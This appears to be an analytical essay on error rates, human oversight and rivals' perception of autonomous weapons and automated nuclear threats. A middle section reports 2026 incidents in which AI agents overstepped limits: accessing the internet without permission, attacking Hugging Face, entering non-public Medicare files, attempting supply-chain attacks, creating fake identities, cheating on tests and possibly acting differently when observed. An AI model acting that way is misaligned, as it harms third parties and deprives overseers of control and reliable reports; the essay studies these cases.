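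Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted switching rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, though, because following correct advice is sensible. Participants also scored an average of only 2.65 out of 5 in practice, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

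Kahn and colleagues examined good and bad AI advice separately in a follow-up with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample, using the easier rounds in which the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |
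| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Predicted chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row adjusts for practice scores, AI background and other differences between the groups, and it comes closest to what an operator wants to know. The cadets' figure in that row is near the one in ten mistakes that the battery's crew missed in the running example, but this shouldn't reassure the operator much. The cadets faced no danger, and they gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so accepting the advice meant changing that answer. The battery's crew sees the machine's classification first and accepts a mistake by letting the countdown run out.

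People in this experiment also rejected correct outputs, far more often than they followed wrong ones, although some may have trusted their own first answer. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. An operator therefore cannot assume that adding a person lowers the risk by a fixed amount.

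Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, 8.5 per cent of the time against 4.6 per cent. Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence of good calibration, meaning that people's beliefs about a system's reliability match its actual reliability. But the cadets relied on a description from the researchers. A real crew gets that description from the operator, so if the operator has misjudged the system, even a careful crew will misjudge it too.

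Better software can also make crews less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an update cuts the battery's false alarms from one in 1,000 aircraft to one in 10,000, but the crew, which used to catch nine in ten of them, now catches only half. Wrongful shots would fall from one in 10,000 aircraft to one in 20,000, while an operator that tested only the software would expect a tenfold drop.

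### What OpenAI knew about its own agents

The 3/n rule also holds only if somebody notices each failure. Two incidents in 2026 show that an operator can miss failures for weeks, even when it keeps detailed records. Both involved AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

For several days in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, knew that it had been attacked, but OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI was testing the agents at the time, and its technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission around late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation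 did not need to stop. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July.

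The other case took longer to surface, and neither side noticed it at first. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents that the Australian government released:

- On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review that covered billions of agent runs.
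- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal, whose staff first saw the message the next day.

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find out what its agent had done and another 29 days to tell the agency. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect the breach. At a parliamentary hearing, an OpenAI executive agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first.

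If an operator notices only a fraction d of its system's failures, n trials with no known failures support an upper bound of 3/(nd) on the failure rate, instead of 3/n. If d is one in ten, 30,000 such trials show only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. A battery that shoots down an airliner leaves wreckage, so d should be close to 1 for mistakes of that kind. It could be much lower for military software that operates inside computer networks. A state whose software had entered a rival's network by mistake might sincerely deny it, and the rival would have little reason to believe the denial. The operator may also be slower than OpenAI to admit a failure it has discovered, unless the two states have agreed to report incidents to each other.

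### Rates from repeated tests

Repeated testing does show how often a system fails when failures are common. A failure that occurs in one run in ten has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 29 independent runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found such a failure in a routine evaluation in late July 2026.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In 10 runs (8.2 per cent), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), taking 17 such actions in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent), taking two. The other five models had no such incidents in 44 runs between them. With about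 nine runs each, having no incidents is compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent, so the test can't show that any one of them was safer than Mythos 5.

AISI had chosen permissive conditions to find out what the models could do. It gave them internet access and switched off their developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and actions. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the permitted limits, although agents also misbehaved in runs without this fault. OpenAI adds that the instructions listed permitted and forbidden systems but didn't specify how the agents could use the internet. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left behind.

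AISI wrote that it could not yet estimate how likely such behaviour was in other settings. It also could not tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test. If a system behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, even a realistic simulation of a crisis may give the wrong estimate of how often it would behave this way in a real one. AISI also acknowledged that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as the models improved.

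A second evaluation found similar behaviour in simulations, with no real targets. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it uses.

OpenAI's own tests gave a more favourable picture of Astra, which OpenAI describes as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In one of these tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket. According to the same post, OpenAI's documentation for Astra also describes outside evaluations in which the model attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a third rate for Sol,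 from AISI's figures for cheating in cybersecurity tests.

| Test, all in 2026 | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, results published in July | Attempting an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal | 12.6% | Mythos Preview, 7.8% |
| AISI, runs in late July | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 3% | Mythos 5, 21% |
| OpenAI, tests for Astra's launch | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | Astra, 0% |

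These figures are compatible because each test used its own tasks and its own definition of failure. They show that a model has no single rate of overstepping its limits. An operator that replaced Sol with Astra could not be sure its system was safer, because Astra's clean record in OpenAI's test did not carry over to AISI's simulations. Settings matter as much as the model. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the settings and instructions of the public ChatGPT product.

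A military crisis differs from these tests more than the tests differ from each other. The agents were language models solving hacking puzzles, whereas an air-defence system classifies radar tracks. No opponent was trying to deceive the agents or reacting with automated systems of its own. A military operator would presumably also put tighter controls on its system than AISI left in place. The system's rate in a crisis could be far lower than the 21 per cent for Mythos 5, or higher if jamming and deception caused failures that no test had included.

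The tests also count unsanctioned actions, most of which would not start a war. In the running example, the battery fires one wrongful shot every 50 days, a risk of 2 per cent a day. The daily escalation risk would be 0.02 per cent if one wrongful shot in a hundred led to disaster, and 1 per cent if half of them did. Even an operator that knew the battery's exact error rate would face this fiftyfold range, because it could not test how two frightened governments would react.

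## Can a rival estimate the risk from outside?

A rival can usually find out that a partially autonomous system exists, but has far more trouble learning whether the system is acting without approval at a given moment, what would trigger it, and how often it errs. The operator may also have reasons to mislead the rival about all three.

### What official documents reveal

A state has the most trouble hiding that a system exists when it wants large numbers of them, because that takes money, staff and new organisations. On 30 September 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would put the American armed forces' scattered drone projects under one headquarters. Two months later, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, published the timetable from a leaked memo, including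 a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. A rival can learn from this roughly how fast the United States hopes to move. But the mission statement Vincent quotes is about industry, cost and adaptation, and doesn't cover which weapons may fire without approval.

Exercises show capability, though governments often stage them for an audience. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, which could supposedly plan their own routes when jammed. Nobody has independently verified the claim, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

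A rival should be able to learn more from doctrine about how much control people keep. The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive also defines operator-supervised weapons, which can act alone while a person watches and can stop them. The air-defence battery on the disputed coast would belong in that class.

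A rival can learn from these definitions how the Pentagon sorts its weapons, but not how it is using any particular one. Michael Horowitz, then in charge of the policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. Officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the directive's review process (DefenseScoop, 2023). The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that American diplomats described in 2016 as deliberately flexible.

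Even American officers have misread the policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* cites a colonel working on defences against drones who said in 2021 that a human had to authorise every engagement, which the directive did not require. A foreign analyst could easily make the same mistake and conclude that American weapons are under tighter control than they are.

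The directive's text may also change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. In October, the Hindustan Times still described the policy using its existing definition.

A less public document points towards more autonomy. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, which is unclassified but was not published. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's forecast of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present. But a rival in a future crisis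 would need to know whether the change had happened, and the Pentagon would not have to announce it.

### Why a setting is harder to see than a missile

A rival may find it harder to detect a change in a weapon's software than a missile deployment. In October 1962, American analysts identified Soviet missiles in Cuba from aerial photographs. The missiles needed trailers, launch sites, fuel equipment and weeks of construction, and Americans could watch from the air as the Soviet Union withdrew them. By contrast, switching a weapon from "fire if approved" to "fire unless stopped" may take a single command. The operator can send that command to every weapon with the same software and reverse it before an inspector arrives.

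Identical vehicles can operate under different degrees of human control. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril markets as able to complete a whole mission while an operator only supervises. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still made the final decision to attack. A rival could use photographs of an Altius to judge what it might be able to do, but couldn't tell from them how much its users allow it to do on its own.

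An aircraft's appearance is a poor guide to its behaviour when its software can change. Hindustan Times reports that the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet that Anduril is building to fly alongside American fighters, has switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-air. The US Air Force separated the software from the aircraft so that it could load new tactics without changing the hardware.

A rival can watch how a system behaves, but it may see very little. An air-defense battery looks the same to a passing aircraft whether it needs its crew's approval to fire or can fire without it. If the crew normally takes about ten seconds to approve a shot, a shot half a second after detection would rule out human approval, but by then the rival has probably lost an aircraft.

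The operator also sees the mistakes that the crew corrects, which the rival does not. In 50 ordinary days, 10,000 harmless aircraft pass the battery, and the software wrongly flags about ten. The crew stops nine of those shots, so the operator has ten errors to study and the rival has about one. The rival has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none, in which case the battery looks just like one whose crew approves every shot and never makes a mistake.

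A system can also behave differently in a crisis than in peacetime. During the Cold War, American aircraft flew along Soviet borders, and sometimes across them, to record the signals of air-defence radars. Armed forces counter this kind of spying by reserving some radar settings for wartime. An operator could do the same with autonomy by having its crew approve every shot while rivals are probing, then turning on the countdown when a crisis begins.

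A rival's spies or hackers might read the system's autonomy setting directly. But the operator could change the setting an hour later, and if it discovered the intrusion, it might think the rival was preparing an attack. Learned systems are also opaque, so the rival would have to copy the system and run it to find out what triggers it.

### What investigators learned from wreckage

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times investigation, Kramer (2026) reported that software had chosen the drone's exact target. Ukrainian officials and drone experts said that Russian operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it looked for something its developers had trained it to recognise, most likely propane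 tanks.

The first physical clues were that the drones had no antennas for communicating with a pilot and carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that can recognise objects in video. The missing antennas ruled out steering by radio, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But a drone could also use such a computer to navigate by landmarks, or to stay locked on a target that a pilot had picked.

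The software provided stronger evidence. Ukrainian officials said that Russia had not encrypted the module, so they could see the terrain images the drone used for navigation and the code that showed which kinds of object it would attack. If the module had been encrypted, their evidence would have been a missing antenna and a computer that costs a few hundred dollars, which would have justified suspicion but little more.

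The Times saw debris from two of the drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was a Jetson Orin, but not what the software did. The description of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia, although the physical evidence is consistent with their account.

People who accept the account can still disagree about what to call the weapon. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) uses the strongest label. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the Times it was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Under the Pentagon's definitions, one could argue that the tanks at one chosen petrol station are a "specific target group", which would make the drone semi-autonomous. Just Security points out that the Pentagon has never made clear how narrow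 such a group must be.

A rival needs to know four things about the system. The investigators found good evidence that it existed and was switched on, and partial evidence of what triggered it, but they learned much less about its error rate. This drone missed, but about five others flew with it, and the investigators could infer little from one miss without a count of attempts and results.

They also learned this after people had died, in a long war that has produced much wreckage. In a crisis between nuclear powers, the rival would want to know before the first shot. Without wreckage or a leak, autonomous attacks can stay hidden for years. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024. The claim became public only in June 2026 and was still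 unconfirmed when the journal covered it that August.

### Who gains from seeming out of control

An operator that wants to coerce its rival gains from seeming less in control than it is. If the rival believes the crew can always stop the battery in time, it will expect the crew to do so and will send its patrol. The operator is therefore tempted to describe its software as unpredictable, its crews as exhausted and its countdown as impossible to cancel.

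An operator that fears blame or a pre-emptive strike has the opposite incentive. It wants airlines, allies and the rival to believe that trained people supervise every shot. One state can easily have both motives at once, since it wants the battery to look dangerous to aircraft that cross the line and safe to all others. The rival receives both messages and may believe the wrong one.

The incentives can change again after a shot. A state that deliberately destroyed a surveillance drone may call it a malfunction to avoid retaliation, while one whose battery fired by mistake may claim the shot was intentional so that it doesn't look incompetent. The rival therefore cannot rely on the operator's explanation to judge whether the escalation was accidental.

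The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that such incentives can lead states into wars that both would rather avoid, because neither can take the other's word about its strength or resolve. In a 1997 article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, he described two ways to make a claim more believable. A state sinks costs when it spends money up front on something, such as mobilising troops, that a state with less at stake would not think worth the money. It ties its hands when it makes backing down more damaging to itself, for example with a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this also makes war more likely because they then find it harder to retreat.

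A rival can apply Fearon's test for claims about resolve to claims about autonomy by asking whether an operator could make the claim just as easily if it were false.

| What the operator does | Kind of signal | What the rival can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Warns privately that it cannot control the battery | Neither | Very little, since an operator in full control could send the same warning |
| Buys hundreds of batteries that can fire automatically | Sunk cost | It values the capability, but it pays the same price whichever mode it uses |
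| Promises publicly that people approve every shot | Tied hands | Something, if a breach is likely to come to light |
| Removes the radio link that could recall a weapon in flight | Tied hands, physically | A good deal about control after launch, if the rival can inspect the weapon |

Software settings are a problem for the public promise because changes to them are hard to detect. Suppose an operator would gain 10 by secretly breaking its promise and lose 40 if anyone found out. It keeps the promise only if the chance of exposure is above 25 per cent. Satellites might well make exposure that likely if the promise concerned missile sites. But if the chance of detecting a changed software setting is 5 per cent, the expected penalty is 2, less than the gain of 10, and the operator breaks its promise. Proposals for verifying human control are largely attempts to raise the chance of detection.

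Physical evidence can change a rival's estimate much more than a claim does. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the operator cannot recall a weapon after launch. If every operator without a recall link says so, and 80 per cent of operators with one falsely say the same, hearing the claim raises the rival's estimate only to 35 per cent. Now suppose the rival instead recovers one of the weapons and finds no antenna. If 90 per cent of weapons without recall lack an antenna, compared with 5 per cent of the others, the rival's estimate rises from 30 to 89 per cent.

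A rival should also give more weight to statements that work against the operator's purpose. If an operator is trying to frighten its rival but admits that its crew can stop every shot, the admission is fairly believable because it reduces the operator's leverage. The same statement deserves more doubt when the operator is trying to avoid blame for a downed airliner. A rival should likewise discount the Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop, though it may be true.

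### The nuclear alert of October 1969

In October 1969, President Richard Nixon tried to alarm the Soviet Union with a nuclear alert that he kept secret from the American public. He wanted Moscow to press North Vietnam to settle the Vietnam War. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, later recalled that Nixon called his approach the "Madman Theory" and wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war.

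From 13 October, American forces put more bombers on ground alert, cancelled training flights, kept radio silence in some places and watched Soviet ships more closely. In late October, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols over Alaska. The planners wanted measures that Soviet intelligence would notice but that would not look like preparations for an immediate attack. Washington did not tell most of the commanders who carried out the alert what it was for.

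Historians know much more about the American side of the alert than about the Soviet side. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri reconstructed it in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), and William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball did so at greater length in *Nixon's Nuclear Specter* (2015). Soviet intelligence very probably noticed at least some of the activity, but it is unclear how Soviet leaders interpreted it. They did not give Nixon the help he wanted on Vietnam, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, did not mention the alert when he met Nixon on 20 October, while it was under way. Moscow was also in a tense border dispute with China, which gave it another possible explanation for unusual American military activity.

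The signal was weak by Fearon's test. The alert used some fuel and disrupted training, but because it was secret, Nixon could end it without embarrassment, and he did. Even if a rival noticed the bombers, it had no clear demand to connect them with and no reason to think Nixon had committed himself to anything.

The alert was still dangerous. Sagan and Suri cite a military report that described some of the bombers' flight patterns as unsafe. Nixon therefore increased the risk of a nuclear accident without any clear evidence that the Soviet leadership felt more pressure.

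An operator that switched its batteries to automatic mode without telling its rival could repeat this mistake. The rival might notice more radar activity, take it for an exercise and fly a patrol into range of the batteries, even though the operator had automated them to keep such patrols away.

### Perimeter, a deterrent kept secret

The Soviet Union kept its partly automated retaliation system, Perimeter, secret from the United States, which it might have deterred. The film *Dr. Strangelove* had satirized such secrecy in 1964, two decades before Perimeter entered service. In the film, a Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter anyone because Moscow has not yet announced it.

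The most detailed accounts of Perimeter come largely from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems and later spoke to Western researchers. In these accounts, the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with the military high command, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these rockets flew over the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

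On this account, people still made the last decision. Other former Soviet officials described something closer to a fully automatic system. American researchers interviewed several former officials in the early 1990s, and the officials disagreed about whether an automatic version had ever entered service. One missile designer said the leadership had rejected it. The American nuclear expert Bruce Blair brought the system to wide public attention in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

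Yarynich's explanation of Perimeter's purpose makes its secrecy less puzzling. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning of attack might feel he had to launch within minutes or lose the chance to retaliate. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, because the Soviet Union could still retaliate if he died. That would calm him whether or not the Americans knew about the system. Secrecy also made it harder for American planners to find ways to disable Perimeter.

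The United States could have worked out that the Soviet Union had some backup command system, because US forces had airborne command posts and rockets that could broadcast launch orders. It would have had much more trouble discovering whether Perimeter was on, what its sensors had to detect and whether the bunker crew could refuse to launch. Even with testimony from people who knew the programme, outsiders still disagree decades later about the role of human judgement in it. An opponent would have had to assess that role during a crisis, without the testimony.

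### Failures that a rival could predict

Commercial AI may make military systems easier for rivals to understand in one respect. If both sides build their weapons from the same computers, public models and training methods, each can study the other's likely mistakes by testing its own equipment.

The Jetson Orin, for example, retails for $249 and up, according to Hindustan Times. An engineer with the recovered code could run it on an identical board and test it on thousands of pictures, instead of waiting for a mistake as a peacetime observer must. The tests would show which harmless objects it mistakes for propane tanks, perhaps more thoroughly than the drone's own developers had checked.

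A rival may be able to estimate some of the risk without the system's code. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues attacked an image classifier that they could use only over the internet. They sent it images and trained a substitute on its answers. They then altered images slightly until the substitute misclassified them, and the original classifier misclassified 84 per cent of the same images. Separately trained language models also share some mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered wrongly on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

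These results support the case that failures are predictable, but they do not give the number the rival needs. Papernot's group designed its images to fool the classifier, so the 84 per cent figure does not show how often ordinary images would fool it. The researchers could also query the classifier as often as they liked, whereas a rival that tests a live air-defence battery may lose aircraft. Radar recordings are also much harder to obtain than photographs of propane tanks, so a rival's substitute for the battery would probably be a poor copy.

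Unlike the operator, the rival knows how it plans to jam, deceive and fly. With a reasonable copy of the system, it could test that plan beforehand and find dangers that the operator's tests had missed.

Knowing exactly which flight patterns trigger the battery could make the threat clearer to a rival but also weaken it, because the rival can avoid those patterns and cross the line with little risk. The operator therefore has a reason to keep the triggers secret and to change the software if it thinks the rival has copied it. The rival's earlier tests may then no longer apply.

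A rival that tests a copy of the software also learns nothing about the people who supervise it. In the running example, fatigue alone made the battery's wrongful shots five times as common, so the rival could measure the software's errors perfectly and still badly misjudge how often the battery would fire wrongly.

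## Do automated threats seem more dangerous to the people threatened?

Members of the public generally see automated threats as more dangerous. In British surveys, they rated nuclear use as more likely when a computer controlled the launch than when a leader did, whether or not their own side did what the threat warned against. British members of parliament (MPs) saw almost no difference in the risk, but they were more willing to back down from the automated threat.

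These results come from three experiments that Schwartz and Horowitz ran between September 2023 and October 2024 to test their argument that automation makes a nuclear threat more credible. They measured credibility by asking people to estimate the percentage chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed a line, and effectiveness by asking how strongly they would support or oppose crossing it.

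### The Estonia experiments

In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Britain is obliged to defend Estonia as a fellow NATO member. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, and Vladimir Putin still leads Russia. As Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) explain in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the same paper, all participants first read a vague warning from Putin not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, and answered questions about it. They then read a version in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack.

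Members of the public were given one of two endings to this version, chosen at random. In the first, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence had confirmed his order to the military. In the second, Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. A computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision, and intelligence had confirmed that the order had been given and that the system was on.

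For Study 2, Schwartz and Horowitz deleted the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might well include an override. The MPs also read this milder wording. Because there were few MPs in the sample, each read both endings, in random order.

| | Public, Study 1 | Public, Study 2 | MPs, Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800, September 2023 | About 1,060, February 2024 | 117, October 2024 |
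| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | +12.3 points | Significant increase | +0.6 points, not significant |
| Effect on the perceived chance of mistaken use if NATO does not cross it | Over +13 points | Significant increase | +1.6 points, not significant |
| Effect on support for crossing the line | Significant decrease | No significant change | About −9 points |

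In Study 1, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed crossing the line under the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent under the human-controlled one. But between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it, depending on the version. Automation did not significantly change how threatening people found Russia or their views on military spending and nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed these answers close to the end of the scale.

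The effect on backing down went in the same direction in Study 2, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Two samples can easily produce one significant and one non-significant result when the underlying effect is the same in both, so the difference does not show that the threat failed because the text no longer gave a computer the final say.

The two endings differ in what triggers a response as well as in who decides. Putin's basic threat covers attacks on Russian forces in Estonia, but the automated system responds to any NATO missile launch or deployment of strike aircraft, and NATO might deploy aircraft without attacking anyone. A reader could reasonably expect this broader trigger to cause more mistakes even if Putin applied it himself, so automation may not explain the whole rise in the perceived risk of accidents.

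### When both risks rise together

In Study 1, automation raised people's estimates of the conditional risk and the background risk by almost the same amount. Only the difference between the two gives a rival a reason to comply, so automation should have added very little deterrence.

In the running example, the rival gains 10 if it defies the threat safely and loses 990 in a disaster. If p₁ is the conditional risk and p₀ the background risk, its gain from defying instead of complying is 10 − 1,000p₁ + 990p₀. Adding 12.3 percentage points to the conditional risk alone lowers this gain by 123, while adding 12.3 points to both risks lowers it by about 1.2. If the background risk rises by 13 points and the conditional risk by 12.3, the gain rises by about 6, making defiance more attractive.

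*Out of the Loop* gives MPs' average estimates of both risks, which allows a similar check. For the human-controlled threat, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 per cent if NATO crossed the line, and the chance of mistaken use at 26.3 per cent if it did not. For the automated threat, the figures were 39.1 and 28.2 per cent. The gap between the two risks narrowed slightly, from about 12 points to 11. Someone who held these average beliefs and weighed only expected gains and losses would cross the line under the human-controlled threat if defending Estonia were worth more than 20 per cent of the loss from a nuclear strike. Under the automated threat, the threshold would fall to 18 per cent. Automation should therefore have made MPs slightly more willing to defy Putin, but they became less willing.

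The survey did not measure the chance that Russia would deliberately use a nuclear weapon even if NATO complied, so this calculation leaves it out. The two averages rose together, but they could also hide differences between respondents. If some thought that automation raised only the conditional risk and others thought that it raised only the background risk, the first group would have good reason to back down.

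Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents might itself encourage a target to back down. That fear is a reason to back down only if doing so makes an accident less likely, for example because Russia would switch the system off sooner. But the threat that people read contained no promise to switch it off, and the question about accidents concerned a situation in which NATO had not crossed the line.

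*Out of the Loop* estimates that perceived credibility accounted for over 25 per cent of the link between automation and opposition to crossing the line in Study 1. This estimate is less certain than the main results because the researchers could randomly assign the type of threat but not what people believed about it.

### Why did the MPs back down?

A drop in support of nine percentage points among 117 MPs is a net change of only ten or eleven people. On the original seven-point scale, automation changed the average answer by 0.18 points, less than half the 0.39-point effect of replacing Putin's vague warning with an explicit human-controlled threat. Automation had the larger effect when Schwartz and Horowitz divided the answers into support and non-support. Support fell by about four percentage points when the threat became explicit and by another nine when it became automated. The nine-point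 figure therefore depends partly on how many MPs were already close to the dividing line. Its p-value of about 0.02 is reasonable evidence of some effect, though weaker than it looks because the study tested three outcomes.

The finding that automation did not affect credibility is more secure. The study detected a 3.6-point increase in the MPs' estimate of nuclear use between the vague warning and the explicit human-controlled threat. It would therefore almost certainly have detected an effect of automation as large as the 12.3 points found among the public. MPs who had given one figure may have felt some pressure to repeat it, but the same pressure applied to their answers about crossing the line, and those did change.

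The MPs' estimates are also surprisingly low for a system that is supposed to launch by itself. Suppose an MP thinks that, after NATO crossed the line, a truly automatic system would launch 95 per cent of the time and Putin would launch 38.5 per cent of the time. An overall estimate of 39.1 per cent would then mean that the MP saw only about a 1 per cent chance of the system being truly automatic. MPs may have assumed that Putin would keep an override, which their version did not rule out, or doubted that the sensors would work.

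Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' willingness to back down. The first is that automation made them less certain of their estimates without changing the estimates. MPs might see a 39 per cent risk from Putin as a fairly firm judgement and a 39 per cent risk from an unfamiliar machine as a guess. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is worth believing in God, even though he may not exist, to avoid any chance of eternal damnation.

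The wager explains the results poorly. If nuclear war counted as an infinite loss, a 38.5 per cent chance of it would already have made MPs back down from Putin's own threat. Backing down would not have made them safe either, because they saw a 28 per cent chance of mistaken use even if NATO complied. A milder version, in which MPs simply dislike unknown odds, is possible, but the evidence for ambiguity aversion is weaker for losses than for gains. MPs gave each estimate as a single percentage, so the survey cannot show whether they were less sure about the machine. Asking for the lowest and highest figures they considered plausible would have tested this directly.

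The second explanation is that automation gives politicians a better excuse to back down. An MP who has promised to defend Estonia could tell voters that the situation changed when Russia put a computer in control of its weapons. This fits the lower support and unchanged risk estimate, since an MP can use the excuse without thinking the danger has increased. It also fits the public's greater fear of the automated threat, because that fear makes voters more likely to accept the excuse. But the survey did not ask MPs about their voters, so the explanation remains a guess. A later experiment could test it by having Putin make the threat privately, so that MPs could not cite it in public.

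MPs may also have expected an automated attack to be worse without thinking it more likely. A leader who has fired one nuclear weapon might stop and negotiate, whereas a computer might keep firing. Since the survey asked only about the chance that "at least one" weapon would be used, this belief would reduce support for crossing the line without changing MPs' answers about the threat's credibility.

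These explanations differ in how much it matters whether a rival can judge the risk. If uncertainty explains the result, a rival that cannot judge the risk may be easier to coerce, at least when it is cautious. If politicians mainly want an excuse, the threat can work on them even when they judge the risk correctly and find that automation has not changed it.

### A system that intelligence has already confirmed

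Schwartz and Horowitz told participants that the system existed, what triggered it, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was on. The experiments therefore assume that rivals have detected the system, which they might never do in a real crisis.

Schwartz and Horowitz accept that uncertainty about whether the system was on could reduce the effect, and say they wanted to compare both threats in a strong form. By a rough calculation, the 12.3-point increase among the public would shrink to about 4.3 points if a government saw only a 35 per cent chance that the system was on and its fear rose in proportion to that belief.

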